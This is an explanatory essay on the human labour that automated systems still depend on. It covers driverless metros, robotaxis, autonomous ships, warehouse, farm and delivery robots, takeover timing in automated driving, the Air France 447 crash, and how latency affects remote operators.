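Metros are a useful case because they have run without drivers for longer than anything else on this scale. Lille opened a driverless line in 1983. By the end of 2018 the world had 64 fully automated lines totalling 1,026 kilometres, according to the *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) from UITP, the international association of public transport operators. UITP expected that length to triple by 2023, but it grew by about 64%. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* gives the 2023 figure as 1,686 kilometres, or 9% of all metro track.

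### What metro drivers do besides driving

Helsinki planned to run its metro without drivers by the end of 2014. Before then, Karvonen and colleagues studied what the drivers contributed, in *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011). They interviewed 12 drivers and traffic controllers, rode in the cab with four drivers, and then asked the staff to explain what was happening in photographs and video from the trips. They also reviewed the metro's records of unusual events from 2006 to 2010.

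They identified four main tasks: operating the train, looking after passengers, watching events outside, and dealing with exceptional situations. In the full text, reprinted in Karvonen's *User Experience Goals in Human-Centred Design of Safety-Critical Systems* (2019), they conclude that basic control of the train is the only part computers could take over without deeper thought about what else would change.

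Much of the hidden work was maintenance. Train doors often failed, especially in winter, and a driver could fix a small fault on the spot and carry on. On a line without drivers, the same fault could hold up every train behind until somebody arrived. Drivers also noticed holes in the trackside fences and small technical problems before they grew. The newer trains raised false alarms at particular points on the track, and the drivers recognised these alarms by their location. With no driver, the alarms would go straight to controllers, who might not know the pattern.

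Drivers also told the control room what was happening, made announcements to keep passengers calm in tunnels, and swapped news about faults when they changed shifts every two hours. Passengers pulled an emergency handle more than twice a week on average, and the driver or a guard dealt with it. If a train had to be evacuated underground, the driver knew the way to the nearest exit. One driver thought passengers wanted a driver there so they could "focus their frustration at someone".

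The metro company chose the participants, and drivers facing the end of their profession had reason to stress how much they did. The researchers acknowledge both problems, but think the second affected drivers' opinions about automation more than their descriptions of the work. They had no driverless line for comparison, so they could show what drivers did but not how badly a metro would run without them.

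Records of delays are less open to that bias. *Challenges with Driverless and Unattended Train Operations*, a thesis about mainline railways, uses them to sort drivers' actions during unplanned events into six categories, including inspecting the train and managing passengers. The most common was detecting that something was wrong. Drivers used four of their senses to do this, and a camera replaces only sight.

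Helsinki never tested the prediction. Its transport operator, Metropolitan Area Transport Ltd, is still recruiting metro drivers and offering to train them (*Become a driver*).

### Staffing a line without drivers

Other cities did remove their drivers. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* (Cohen et al., 2015) used questionnaires, interviews and data from 23 lines to estimate that unattended trains could reduce staff by 30% to 70%. The saving in wages is smaller if the remaining staff earn more. For example, if a line keeps half its staff and pays them 20% more, its wage bill falls by 40%. Unattended lines also cost more to build. Limited data suggested that they were more reliable, which is some evidence against the fear that small faults would bring them to a halt.

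The range is wide partly because metros use people differently. Imperial College researchers found that some metros whose trains can run unattended still put an attendant on every train, for example to help passengers. Community of Metros' *Research* contrasts these metros with London's Docklands Light Railway, where an attendant closes the doors. In Baum and Laux's terms, the Docklands attendant is in the loop each time a train leaves a station, while an attendant who only helps passengers is not, because the train would leave without her.

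In Nuremberg, according to *Automation Myth #1*, the operator retrained some drivers as service staff who advise passengers in stations and step in when a train has a problem. RATP Dev, part of the group that runs the Paris metro, lists more staff on the ground to help passengers among the benefits of automating line 4. This is the company's own claim about a project that cost about €480 million, but it is plausible. A line 4 driver whom RATP interviewed before the conversion was complete said that her only real interaction with passengers was over the loudspeakers. Staff on the platform can talk to passengers face to face. Moving drivers out of the cab therefore probably improves communication on an ordinary day, but worsens it when a train stops between stations, because the nearest employee may be several minutes' walk away.

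The Helsinki plan shows that removing drivers does not always save on wages. According to RMT London Calling, a British trade union website, 130 guards would have replaced the 83 drivers, because guards often have to work in pairs for safety. Guards would have earned €2,200 a month, compared with €2,800 to €3,000 for drivers. On those figures, the monthly wage bill would have risen by 15% to 23%. The union feared that the metro would get rid of the guards too once passengers were used to driverless trains.

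Operators sometimes automate for reasons other than saving wages. Railway Gazette reports that Jean Castex, then head of RATP, proposed automating two more Paris lines partly because drivers were hard to recruit.

### Cleaning and recovering robotaxis

A metro operator can put its former drivers on the platforms, where the passengers are. A robotaxi's passengers get in and out all over a city, so most of the maintenance waits until the car returns to a depot. Workers clean Waymo's electric cars when the cars come back to charge. One former contractor said cleaners received extra pay for a shift in which they dealt with a biohazard. A job advertisement from Moove, which looks after Waymo's cars in Miami, lists vomit and blood among the things a cleaner must handle.

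A taxi driver can check the back seat after every trip, but a depot worker sees it only when the car returns to charge. Companies therefore also rely on cameras and passengers. Waymo's remote staff can check the cabin through its interior cameras. Passengers pay $50 if they report their own spill and $100 if they leave it for the next passenger to find. The higher fee gives them a reason to do the inspection that a driver used to do. This doesn't always work. A frequent rider in Los Angeles told Transport Topics that she had found rubbish and alcohol in some cars, though she still considered them cleaner than most taxis with drivers.

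Recovering a stranded car is harder to postpone. After the San Francisco blackout, roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved dozens of Waymo cars. KQED reports that Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the city's fire department, told the supervisors that firefighters usually phone the company and ask a remote operator to move the car. When they can't get through or the operator can't move it, firefighters have to move it themselves. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, objected to making firefighters "default roadside assistance".

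Emergency services can prepare for this. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin, an official said that crews had trained for such a situation and resolved it quickly, without a significant effect on patient care, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). But the city provides that training, which also takes time. Bryant Walker Smith argues that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving, and that a company has less incentive to fix a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it. No one seems to have added up the cost, so the size of the subsidy is unclear, but his point about incentives doesn't depend on it. If a city billed the company for each recovery, the company would have a reason to keep more roadside staff.

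### Ships with nobody aboard

A tow truck can reach a stranded taxi, but a ship in the middle of an ocean may be days from the nearest mechanic. On an ordinary cargo ship, engineers live on board and do much of the maintenance at sea. They clean filters, replace worn parts and improvise when something unexpected breaks. If nobody is aboard, this work has to wait until the ship is in port, or the ship needs enough spare machinery to keep going after a failure.

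The *Mayflower Autonomous Ship*, a 15-metre research vessel built by the marine research organisation ProMare with IBM, had software that could navigate an ocean, but it needed people for repairs as small as replacing a failed switch. In June 2021 it left Plymouth in England to cross the Atlantic and turned back within days because part of its generator's exhaust system had broken. It tried again in 2022 and reached the United States, but only after electrical faults forced it to divert first to the Azores and then to Nova Scotia, where people could go aboard and fix it.

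The first commercial projects have avoided the problem by staying close to land. The *Yara Birkeland*, a battery-powered Norwegian container ship, sails a short coastal route. Its battery and electric motors have fewer moving parts to maintain than a large diesel engine, and a mechanic is never far away. It still entered service in 2022 with a crew.

In 2025, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, set a timetable for a code on autonomous ships. Its safety committee was to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 to gain experience with it. A mandatory code is due by July 2030 and would take effect in January 2032. Until then, the binding conventions are those written for ships with crews. Under the principles agreed for the new code, every autonomous ship must have a human master, who need not be on board. If the ship has no crew, a master ashore can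 still answer radio calls from other vessels but cannot send anyone to the engine room.

### Working around robots in warehouses and barns

In many of Amazon's warehouses, low robots carry shelves of goods to people who stand at fixed stations and pick out the items. This spares the workers miles of walking. An employee still has to go in to fetch anything that falls from a shelf, wearing a vest that makes the robots keep clear.

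In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses, using the records that US employers file with the federal workplace safety regulator. Severe injuries were about 40% less common at the robotic warehouses, but minor ones were about 77% more common.

The effect on total injuries depends on the initial mix of severe and minor ones. If a warehouse started with 50 of each, its total would rise from 100 to about 119, of which only 30 would be severe. The total falls only if severe injuries originally outnumbered minor ones by nearly two to one. Most people would probably accept several strained wrists to avoid one crushed foot, so a higher total could still be an improvement.

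The likely explanation is that robots remove some of the heavy and hazardous work and leave people with a faster, more repetitive job at the station. If so, the minor injuries come from the pace as much as from the machines, and a company could reduce them by lowering its targets. The comparison alone isn't enough to confirm this, because Amazon didn't assign robots to warehouses at random, and warehouses with and without robots may differ in age, size and the goods they handle.

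Milking robots changed farmers' hours more than the physical strain of their work. On a conventional dairy farm, someone milks the herd at fixed times, usually twice a day, beginning early in the morning. With a robot, each cow walks into a stall whenever she wants, and the machine attaches itself and milks her. Tse and colleagues (2018) surveyed 217 Canadian farms that had made the change, and the farmers estimated that milking-related work had fallen from 5.2 hours a day to 2.0. Farmers who bought an expensive machine may overstate its benefits, but the reduction is too large for that to explain all of it.

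The remaining two hours include cleaning the robot, checking its data and fetching cows that haven't come to be milked. The rest of the time, the farmer is on call. If the robot stops at three in the morning, it sends an alarm to her phone, and she can't wait until breakfast to fix it because the cows still need milking. Hansen (2015) interviewed farmers in Jæren, Norway, and found that robots gave them more flexible days, but that the constant possibility of an alarm was stressful for some.

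Working hours don't measure this burden. A farmer who gets one alarm a week might spend only half an hour on it, yet she has to stay within reach of the barn for all 168 hours. Waymo can spread its requests over 70 agents who go home at the end of a shift. A family farm may have only one or two people to answer alarms, so automation can reduce both their work and their time off.

### Passengers who don't wake up

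Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo car on a six-minute trip home in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door. The trip had ended nearly an hour earlier. A remote assistant had tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers, then called 911.

Austin's emergency services call people like him "sleepers" and received 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Only about 3% of those calls led to a trip to hospital. According to Austin officials, San Francisco had 250 similar incidents in 2025. Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* describes three earlier calls of this kind, made by Cruise's staff within a couple of months. We can't say how often passengers fall asleep, or whether the rate is declining, without knowing the number of late-night rides.

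The remote staff have reason to call. They can see the passenger through a camera and speak to him, but they can't shake his shoulder. If an assistant can't tell whether he is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack. About three of the 99 passengers did need hospital care, and for them a delay might have mattered. A driver could have told within seconds that most of the others didn't need it. Without a driver, the city sends an ambulance or a fire engine to check.

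This is a poor use of a fire crew, and there are cheaper ways to check. A company could fit sensors that detect breathing, or vibrate the seat before anyone calls 911. It could also send its own roadside staff when an assistant can see that the passenger is breathing normally, and call 911 only when nobody can tell. Sending its own staff would shift some of the cost from the city to the company.

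Remote staff also have to decide when to report passengers to the police. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from a Waymo car. The company disabled the car and alerted the police. Many taxi drivers would have called the police too, particularly if they couldn't tell whether the guns were real, but passengers can see a taxi driver and may not realise that an employee can look into a car that seems empty. The cameras make this reporting possible, and they also allowed an assistant to help a woman who went into labour in a Waymo car in San Francisco.

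### Talking to the emergency services

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl outside a school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue of traffic and run across the road between two vehicles. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

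The agent communicated for the driverless car by calling 911 and made a decision by directing it to the kerb. A driver at the scene could also have checked on the girl and stayed with her. Other adults were around at the school at half past eight, but on an empty road at night, a phone call from another state might be the only help an injured person got at first.

Calls from responders to companies have been less reliable, as when the dispatcher was left on hold during the blackout. AB 1777, a 2024 California law, requires a human operator to answer such calls within 30 seconds. Compliance is easy to check because phone systems record how long each caller waits. The rule is harder to meet when hundreds of a company's cars are stuck, which is when responders most need to get through.

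A prompt answer helps only if the person who answers can do something about the car, and Rabbitt's account suggests that they sometimes can't. A regulator could also measure the time from the start of a call until the car is out of the way, which is what matters to an ambulance crew.

Before making the call, a firefighter has to work out which company operates the car. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, wants all the companies to use the same procedure for immobilising a car, opening its doors and contacting its remote staff. He points out that a crew with four minutes to reach an emergency can't spend them looking up the instructions for a particular model. His request is easy to meet and seems hard to object to, since companies can share a standard and still compete, as car manufacturers have done for a century with the position of the brake pedal.

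Police and firefighters normally direct drivers by waving, putting out cones or lighting flares. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to the companies that some cars had been driving through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and cones and obstructing ambulances. Calling a phone line takes longer than waving, and is particularly hard for someone already holding a hose. San Francisco's emergency services suggested sending their "avoid the area" notices directly to Waymo's software, which would keep cars away without anybody having to call. At the hearing in March, the company's representative said he couldn't commit to it.

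### What people on the pavement do for delivery robots

Delivery robots get help from people who don't work for the company. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks following delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. They interviewed the robots' field operators, whom customers were not supposed to notice, along with staff at 15 businesses and more than 30 people who regularly shared the pavement with the robots.

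Shop staff did the most work. A human courier comes in, picks up the order and leaves, but someone has to carry a robot's order outside and load it. Staff also had to watch a separate app and enter preparation times. When an order was too big for one robot, they split it between several and used the app's "SOS" button to call for another. If nobody opened the lid in time, the app kept beeping, and then the platform phoned. One employee, alone at the counter, said she couldn't keep up with the alerts.

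People outside helped in smaller ways. A courier who knew that two robots came past together at lunchtime moved his cart aside for them, and other street workers cleared obstacles before the robots arrived. If a parked bicycle blocked the way, a robot might wait until someone moved it. *With a Little Help of Humans* (Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss, 2022) describes delivery robots in Estonia that got stuck in snow and depended on passers-by to free them.

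Pedestrians mostly stepped aside. When a person was in the way, the robot honked or played a recorded request to let it pass, but it went silently around dogs, signs and boxes. Cheon and Shin use the term "robot privilege" for the resulting expectation that people will yield. The robots could go around obstacles, but their operators or designers had chosen to make people move instead.

Whether all this is labour is disputed. Cheon and Shin argue that a successful delivery is a collective achievement, and that robots redistribute labour instead of replacing it, often to people whose contribution nobody sees. They count pedestrians who yield to a robot, or redirect one that is stuck, as part of what sustains it. One could object that labour means work done for pay or under an obligation, and that making room on a pavement is ordinary courtesy, which people also extend to prams and wheelchairs.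 The shops had agreed to take part. Several valued the publicity, and one owner said the robots cost nothing.

It helps to separate the cases by asking what the company would have to pay for if people stopped. If shop staff refused to load the robots, the company would need to hire someone to do it or build a machine that could. Couriers were paid to do this work, so it still seems to be labour when a café employee does it. The café pays her wages, but the robot company gets the loading free. Clearing a path every lunchtime is a smaller version of the same thing. A pedestrian who steps aside once does very little, and if that counted as labour, so would most of what happens in a street. Many pedestrians stepping aside may still make the robots much faster, and the company gets that free as well.

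Official figures are unlikely to include this help. Baemin reports that its robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, but it can presumably count only the times its own staff step in. A stranger who lifts a robot over a kerb leaves the figure unchanged, or even raises it if an operator would otherwise have had to intervene.

The people who help also differ in how easily they can stop helping. Some shop owners refused robot orders at busy times, when loading the robot would have kept other customers waiting. Street workers could leave their carts where they were. Someone on crutches who meets a honking robot on a narrow pavement has fewer options, and never agreed to take part in the trial.

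## Timing: acting throughout, taking over, or reviewing afterwards

When a machine stops doing its job, the person taking over may have a lot of time or very little to understand the problem and deal with it. A farmer whose milking robot stops at three in the morning has time to get dressed and find the fault, but an airline pilot whose autopilot disconnects may have less than a minute to prevent a crash.

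People can act at several points in a machine's work, and each requires them to know different things.

| When the person acts | What they must know at that moment | Errors they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout, by controlling the machine | Its present state and how it responds to each input | Any that develop slowly enough for a human reaction, though people also add errors of their own |
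| Before each action, by approving it | What the machine proposes, and enough about the situation to judge it | A bad proposal, but not a good one that the machine never made |
| During the work, by watching and stepping in | What normal operation looks like | Those they notice in time |
| When the machine requests a takeover | What has failed, what the machine was doing, and how to control it | Only those that lie ahead once they have understood the situation |
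| Afterwards, by reviewing the record | What happened and why | Repetitions of the same error |

In Baum and Laux's terms, a person who controls the machine or approves its actions is in the loop, and one who watches it is on the loop. Someone waiting for a takeover request has no part in the work until the request arrives, and may then have to do all of the work. A reviewer has far more time to think but can't change what has already happened. Review therefore suits work that people can undo, such as a software agent's edits to a document, better than it suits driving.

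### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants, made the classic argument that people make poor emergency replacements for machines. *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that automating a process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them.

She begins by saying that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. To check this, researchers would need to compare an operator's tasks before and after automation. The Helsinki metro study examined only the tasks before automation.

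In an automated system, the operator mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. A takeover usually happens after something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average then. Records of the machine's condition at each takeover would show whether the trouble usually comes first. Tesla's few crashes under remote control fit this pattern, since in most of them the car was already stuck when the operator took over.

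The operator is meanwhile losing practice. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and oscillates around the target. Physical skills fade without use, she argues, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again. But the studies she cites compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they show how much difference skill makes without measuring how fast it fades. To measure that, researchers would need to test the same people over several years, or compare similar people who had done different amounts of manual work.

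Operators also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act on much less information. An experiment could test how much this background matters by giving people different amounts of time to study a process before they take control.

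Monitoring a machine is a poor substitute for operating it. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention to a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. If they installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good way to judge whether a particular decision is right, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The half-hour limit may not apply on a busy road, where a driver has more to look at, so it needs testing in cars.

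She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Her argument doesn't show that automation makes a system more dangerous overall. Suppose that people running a process by hand have ten accidents in a million hours. A machine running it has two accidents in the same time, plus 100 failures that a person must handle. If people in good practice let 1% of those failures become accidents, the total is three. If lack of practice raises the share to 5%, the total is seven. The loss of skill more than doubles the accidents, but the process is still safer than when people ran it by hand.

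### Do people cope worse when more is automated?

Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested part of this argument in 2014 by combining 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the results always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means they always fell.

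Performance improved with more automation while the machine worked (an average score of +0.51 across 16 experiments), but got worse with more automation when the machine broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine). The researchers compare this pattern to felling trees, where taller trees fall farther. People also tended to be less aware of what was going on, though results differed between experiments.

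The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments where the machine went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. There the score after a breakdown was −0.90, though the scores measure how consistently performance fell, not how far. The result suggests that designers who expect people to take over should leave some of the choosing to them. But only two of the six experiments behind this comparison measured performance after a breakdown, so this is a promising idea, not an established rule.

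Most of the participants were students. Three of the 18 experiments used experts, including pilots and air traffic controllers, in realistic simulations. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that this changed the trade-off, but three experiments are too few to establish whether professionals would do better. A broader review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey in 2010 found complacency, meaning too little checking of a machine that usually works, in both experts and novices. It appeared mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. These findings make it hard to blame complacency on laziness. Checking a machine that is nearly always right seldom reveals an error, so a busy person has reason to focus on other tasks.

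Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic objection. They accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies reasonably, but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so an experiment with a simplified task may leave out whatever matters most. This is a good reason not to apply the scores directly to a cockpit or a power station, but the direction of the effect remains plausible, particularly where accident investigations support it.

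Research on partly automated cars, in which the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout, has produced conflicting results. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road. Studies also disagree about mental workload, with some finding that automation put it at an unsuitable level and others finding it about the same as in ordinary driving. Individual cases, such as the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, show that looking away is dangerous. How often drivers look away probably depends on the car, the road and how long they have used the system.

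### How quickly drivers take over

A driver who doesn't have to watch the road depends on the car to request a takeover in time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies measured the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 average times for different groups and conditions, the overall average was 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 70 mph covers about 85 metres in that time.

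The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because drivers who have more time use more of it. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where nobody had reason to hurry. Comparisons within single studies show the effect of each condition more clearly:

- Drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer on average.
- Drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first.
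- A sound or vibration saved about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual request, although few studies tested this.
- Looking at something that drivers didn't have to hold added only about 0.3 seconds.

Age had no consistent effect. Older drivers may react more slowly in simple tests but take over more cautiously, and so sooner.

Three seconds' notice may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents depend on the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep, rather than the average. Studies also tended to leave out drivers who never responded, which makes the average response time too low. If one driver in a thousand failed to respond, the average would barely change, but a million cars that each made one request a day would produce a thousand unanswered requests every day.

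Participants probably also performed better than they would in everyday driving. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so many had recent practice. Only five studies used a real car.

A quick response can also be a bad one, because drivers under pressure sometimes brake or steer dangerously hard. The measured time ends as soon as they touch the controls, when they may not yet know what is in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews, which suggest that less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and about ten seems adequate. These figures don't cover drivers who are asleep.

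### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders. The captain had left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 a.m. UTC, leaving two co-pilots in charge. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and his colleague 6,547.

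At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings no longer agreed. The co-pilot said, "I have the controls." The aircraft rolled 8.4 degrees to the right within two seconds, and he corrected with large side-to-side movements while pulling the nose up. Five seconds after the disconnection, a warning of an approaching stall sounded briefly. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

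Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds". He began reading out messages from a screen, then noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. The colleague lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. Within 31 seconds of the disconnection, the left-hand display was showing the correct airspeed again.

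Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning came back and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The co-pilot applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain returned, 97 seconds after the disconnection, it was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute. Neither he nor the co-pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

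Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. BEA thinks surprise explains much of the first excessive pull on the stick, and that lack of training made it worse. Because the co-pilots had never had this practice, they are closer to the later generation that worried Bainbridge than to operators whose skills have faded. She thought the first automated systems relied on skills their operators had learned by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

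**Displays.** The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message about it to the crew. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. Green guidance bars disappeared and reappeared, at times directing the pilot to raise the nose. An alarm signalling that the aircraft had left its assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

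The stall warning was misleading at a critical moment. By design, it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle readings as invalid. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he then pulled the nose up, and the warning stopped.

**Handover.** The autopilot disconnected without notice, but the airspeed readings had started to fail only about a second earlier, so there was almost nothing to warn the crew about. They also had more time than it must have seemed. Someone had to control the roll, but the aircraft would have stayed practically level without any forward or backward movement of the stick. The left airspeed reading was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the right one for about a minute at most. The sudden handover mattered mainly because it startled the co-pilot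 into pulling hard on the stick. The captain, by contrast, did return too late, because by then even a crew that understood the problem probably could not have recovered.

It is hard to say which of these mattered most, but earlier incidents offer some evidence. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise also failed to use the emergency procedure, and almost all those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. They had similar training and displays, yet they kept the aircraft near its intended path. The sustained climb set this flight apart, and BEA offers several possible reasons for it without choosing one. So poor training and confusing displays made a disaster possible but not inevitable. This also weakens the accident as proof of Bainbridge's argument, since many pilots with the same lack of practice survived the same failure.

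Those incidents gave people a chance to act before Flight 447. Airbus and Air France knew about the icing and had decided to replace the probes. Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before Flight 447 took off. But reviewers had focused on the equipment and had not recognised crews' repeated failure to follow the procedure as a danger in itself. Pilots' reports were often too vague to reveal it. A review can prevent a repetition only if reviewers examine people's actions as well as the equipment failure.

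In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal. Airways, an aviation magazine, reports that the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing and inadequate pilot training. Airbus (2026) is appealing and says the judgment contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions.

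### Ways to avoid a sudden handover

People can be kept active while the machine works. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand briefly each shift, or giving them simulator practice where manual operation is impractical. Regular practice should preserve ordinary handling skills, but it's less useful for rare emergencies. Trainers can't simulate faults that no one has thought of, and the pilots of Flight 447 had done simulator exercises in which they more or less knew what was coming. Trainers can vary the exercises and teach general strategies, but they can't fully reproduce the shock of a real failure.

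Bainbridge thinks it would be a mistake to make a machine fail on purpose now and then to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Leaving more decisions to people avoids that problem but gives up some of the improvement in everyday performance that automation brings. If the machine seldom fails, this loss could easily be larger than the benefit in emergencies.

Another option is to warn the driver earlier. Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors that see farther ahead and communication between vehicles, and would forbid handheld tasks if an urgent takeover is possible. To give ten seconds' notice at 70 mph, the car must detect a problem more than 300 metres away. This is easy for the end of a mapped area and often possible for roadworks, but impossible when a sensor fails without warning or a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The car still has to deal with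 those cases by itself.

The most complete solution is for the machine to reach a safe stop without anyone's help. Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the straightforward answer when stopping is simple and cheap. She also argued that a process that can fail dangerously within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A robotaxi can usually stop, so its passengers can sleep without endangering anyone, but pilots have to stabilise an aircraft because it can't stop in the air.

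A safe stop removes the sudden handover, but somebody then has to get the machine moving again. The San Francisco blackout showed how much work this can create. A stop that is safe for the passengers can endanger others, like the one that held up the ambulance in Austin. Robotaxi companies therefore need remote assistants and roadside staff even when their cars can stop safely.

People who help stuck cars remotely have an easier task than a pilot who must take over in flight, because the car is stopped and they can rewind the video to see how it got stuck. But Bainbridge's argument also applies to them. As the cars improve, they will need help less often and in stranger situations, so their helpers will get less practice. A remote driver who moves a car only a few times a year may well steer it into a fence, even at walking pace. Companies can train these drivers regularly on a closed course,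 but the training will cost more per rescue as rescues become rarer.

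## Place: how distance changes the work

A remote driver who steers a car into a fence at walking pace may lack practice, but distance also puts him at a disadvantage. He sees the kerb on a screen, slightly late, and can't feel the wheels hit it.

Moving a role away from the machine can add delay, take away sensations such as movement and sound, change who the person works with, and let the employer hire in a different labour market. These effects don't all grow with distance. A surgeon who moves a few metres from the operating table to a robot's controls has hardly any delay, but may no longer need the colleague who used to stand opposite. An agent in the Philippines who answers a query from a car in Phoenix has a longer delay, which may not matter, and works in a country where wages are much lower.

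### How long the signal takes

Latency is the delay before a distant person sees an event at the machine, or before the machine receives that person's reply. The companies gave the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey the following one-way latencies, in milliseconds (ms). A dash means the office's report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
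| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Tesla's silence matters most, because its operators sometimes drive the cars.

Waymo argues that physical distance matters much less than the route a signal takes through the network. Its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replies that the company's own figure for the Philippines undermines this argument. Both have a point. Light in an optical fibre takes about 8 ms to cover 1,000 miles, which is too little to notice. But it takes nearly 60 ms to cross the Pacific from California to Manila, so distance alone accounts for more than half of the extra 100 ms to Manila.

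Whether 100 ms matters depends on what the person is doing. A remote driver who sees the car drifting left turns the wheel to the right until the picture shows the car pointing straight ahead. If the picture is late, the car straightens before he sees it, so he turns too far and must correct in the other direction. The delay includes the time for the picture to reach the driver and for his response to reach the car. On Waymo's figures, this round trip would take about 300 ms from a US centre and 500 ms from the Philippines. At 30 mph, a car travels four metres in 300 ms. Waymo says that remote driving is far more sensitive to latency than the advice its agents give.

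Suppose a parked car sends a remote agent a question about which lane some traffic cones have closed, and the agent takes five seconds to look and answer. An extra 100 ms in each direction makes that 5.2 seconds, and the cones are still there. The answer is useful only if it stays true for longer than the total time from picture to action. Cones may stay in place for hours, but a gap in traffic may last only a second or two. Most of the delay comes from looking and thinking, so a slow agent in Michigan could give a more outdated answer than a quick one in the Philippines.

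Delay matters more when an agent has to tell the car whether a school bus is showing its signals, because the signals can change within seconds and the car may not catch a wrong answer, as happened in Austin. Markey's office says that no research or federal standard has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. A useful standard would limit how old the information can be when the car acts on it, including the time the agent spends thinking.

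### Experiments with delayed driving

In a 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, people drove with delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports that the 150 ms delay did not significantly impair their driving. At 300 ms they drove clearly worse in demanding tasks such as steering between pylons, though they often coped in simpler or slower ones. Markey's office cites the same study as evidence that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. That is reasonable for difficult manoeuvres, but the study doesn't establish a limit for every kind of driving.

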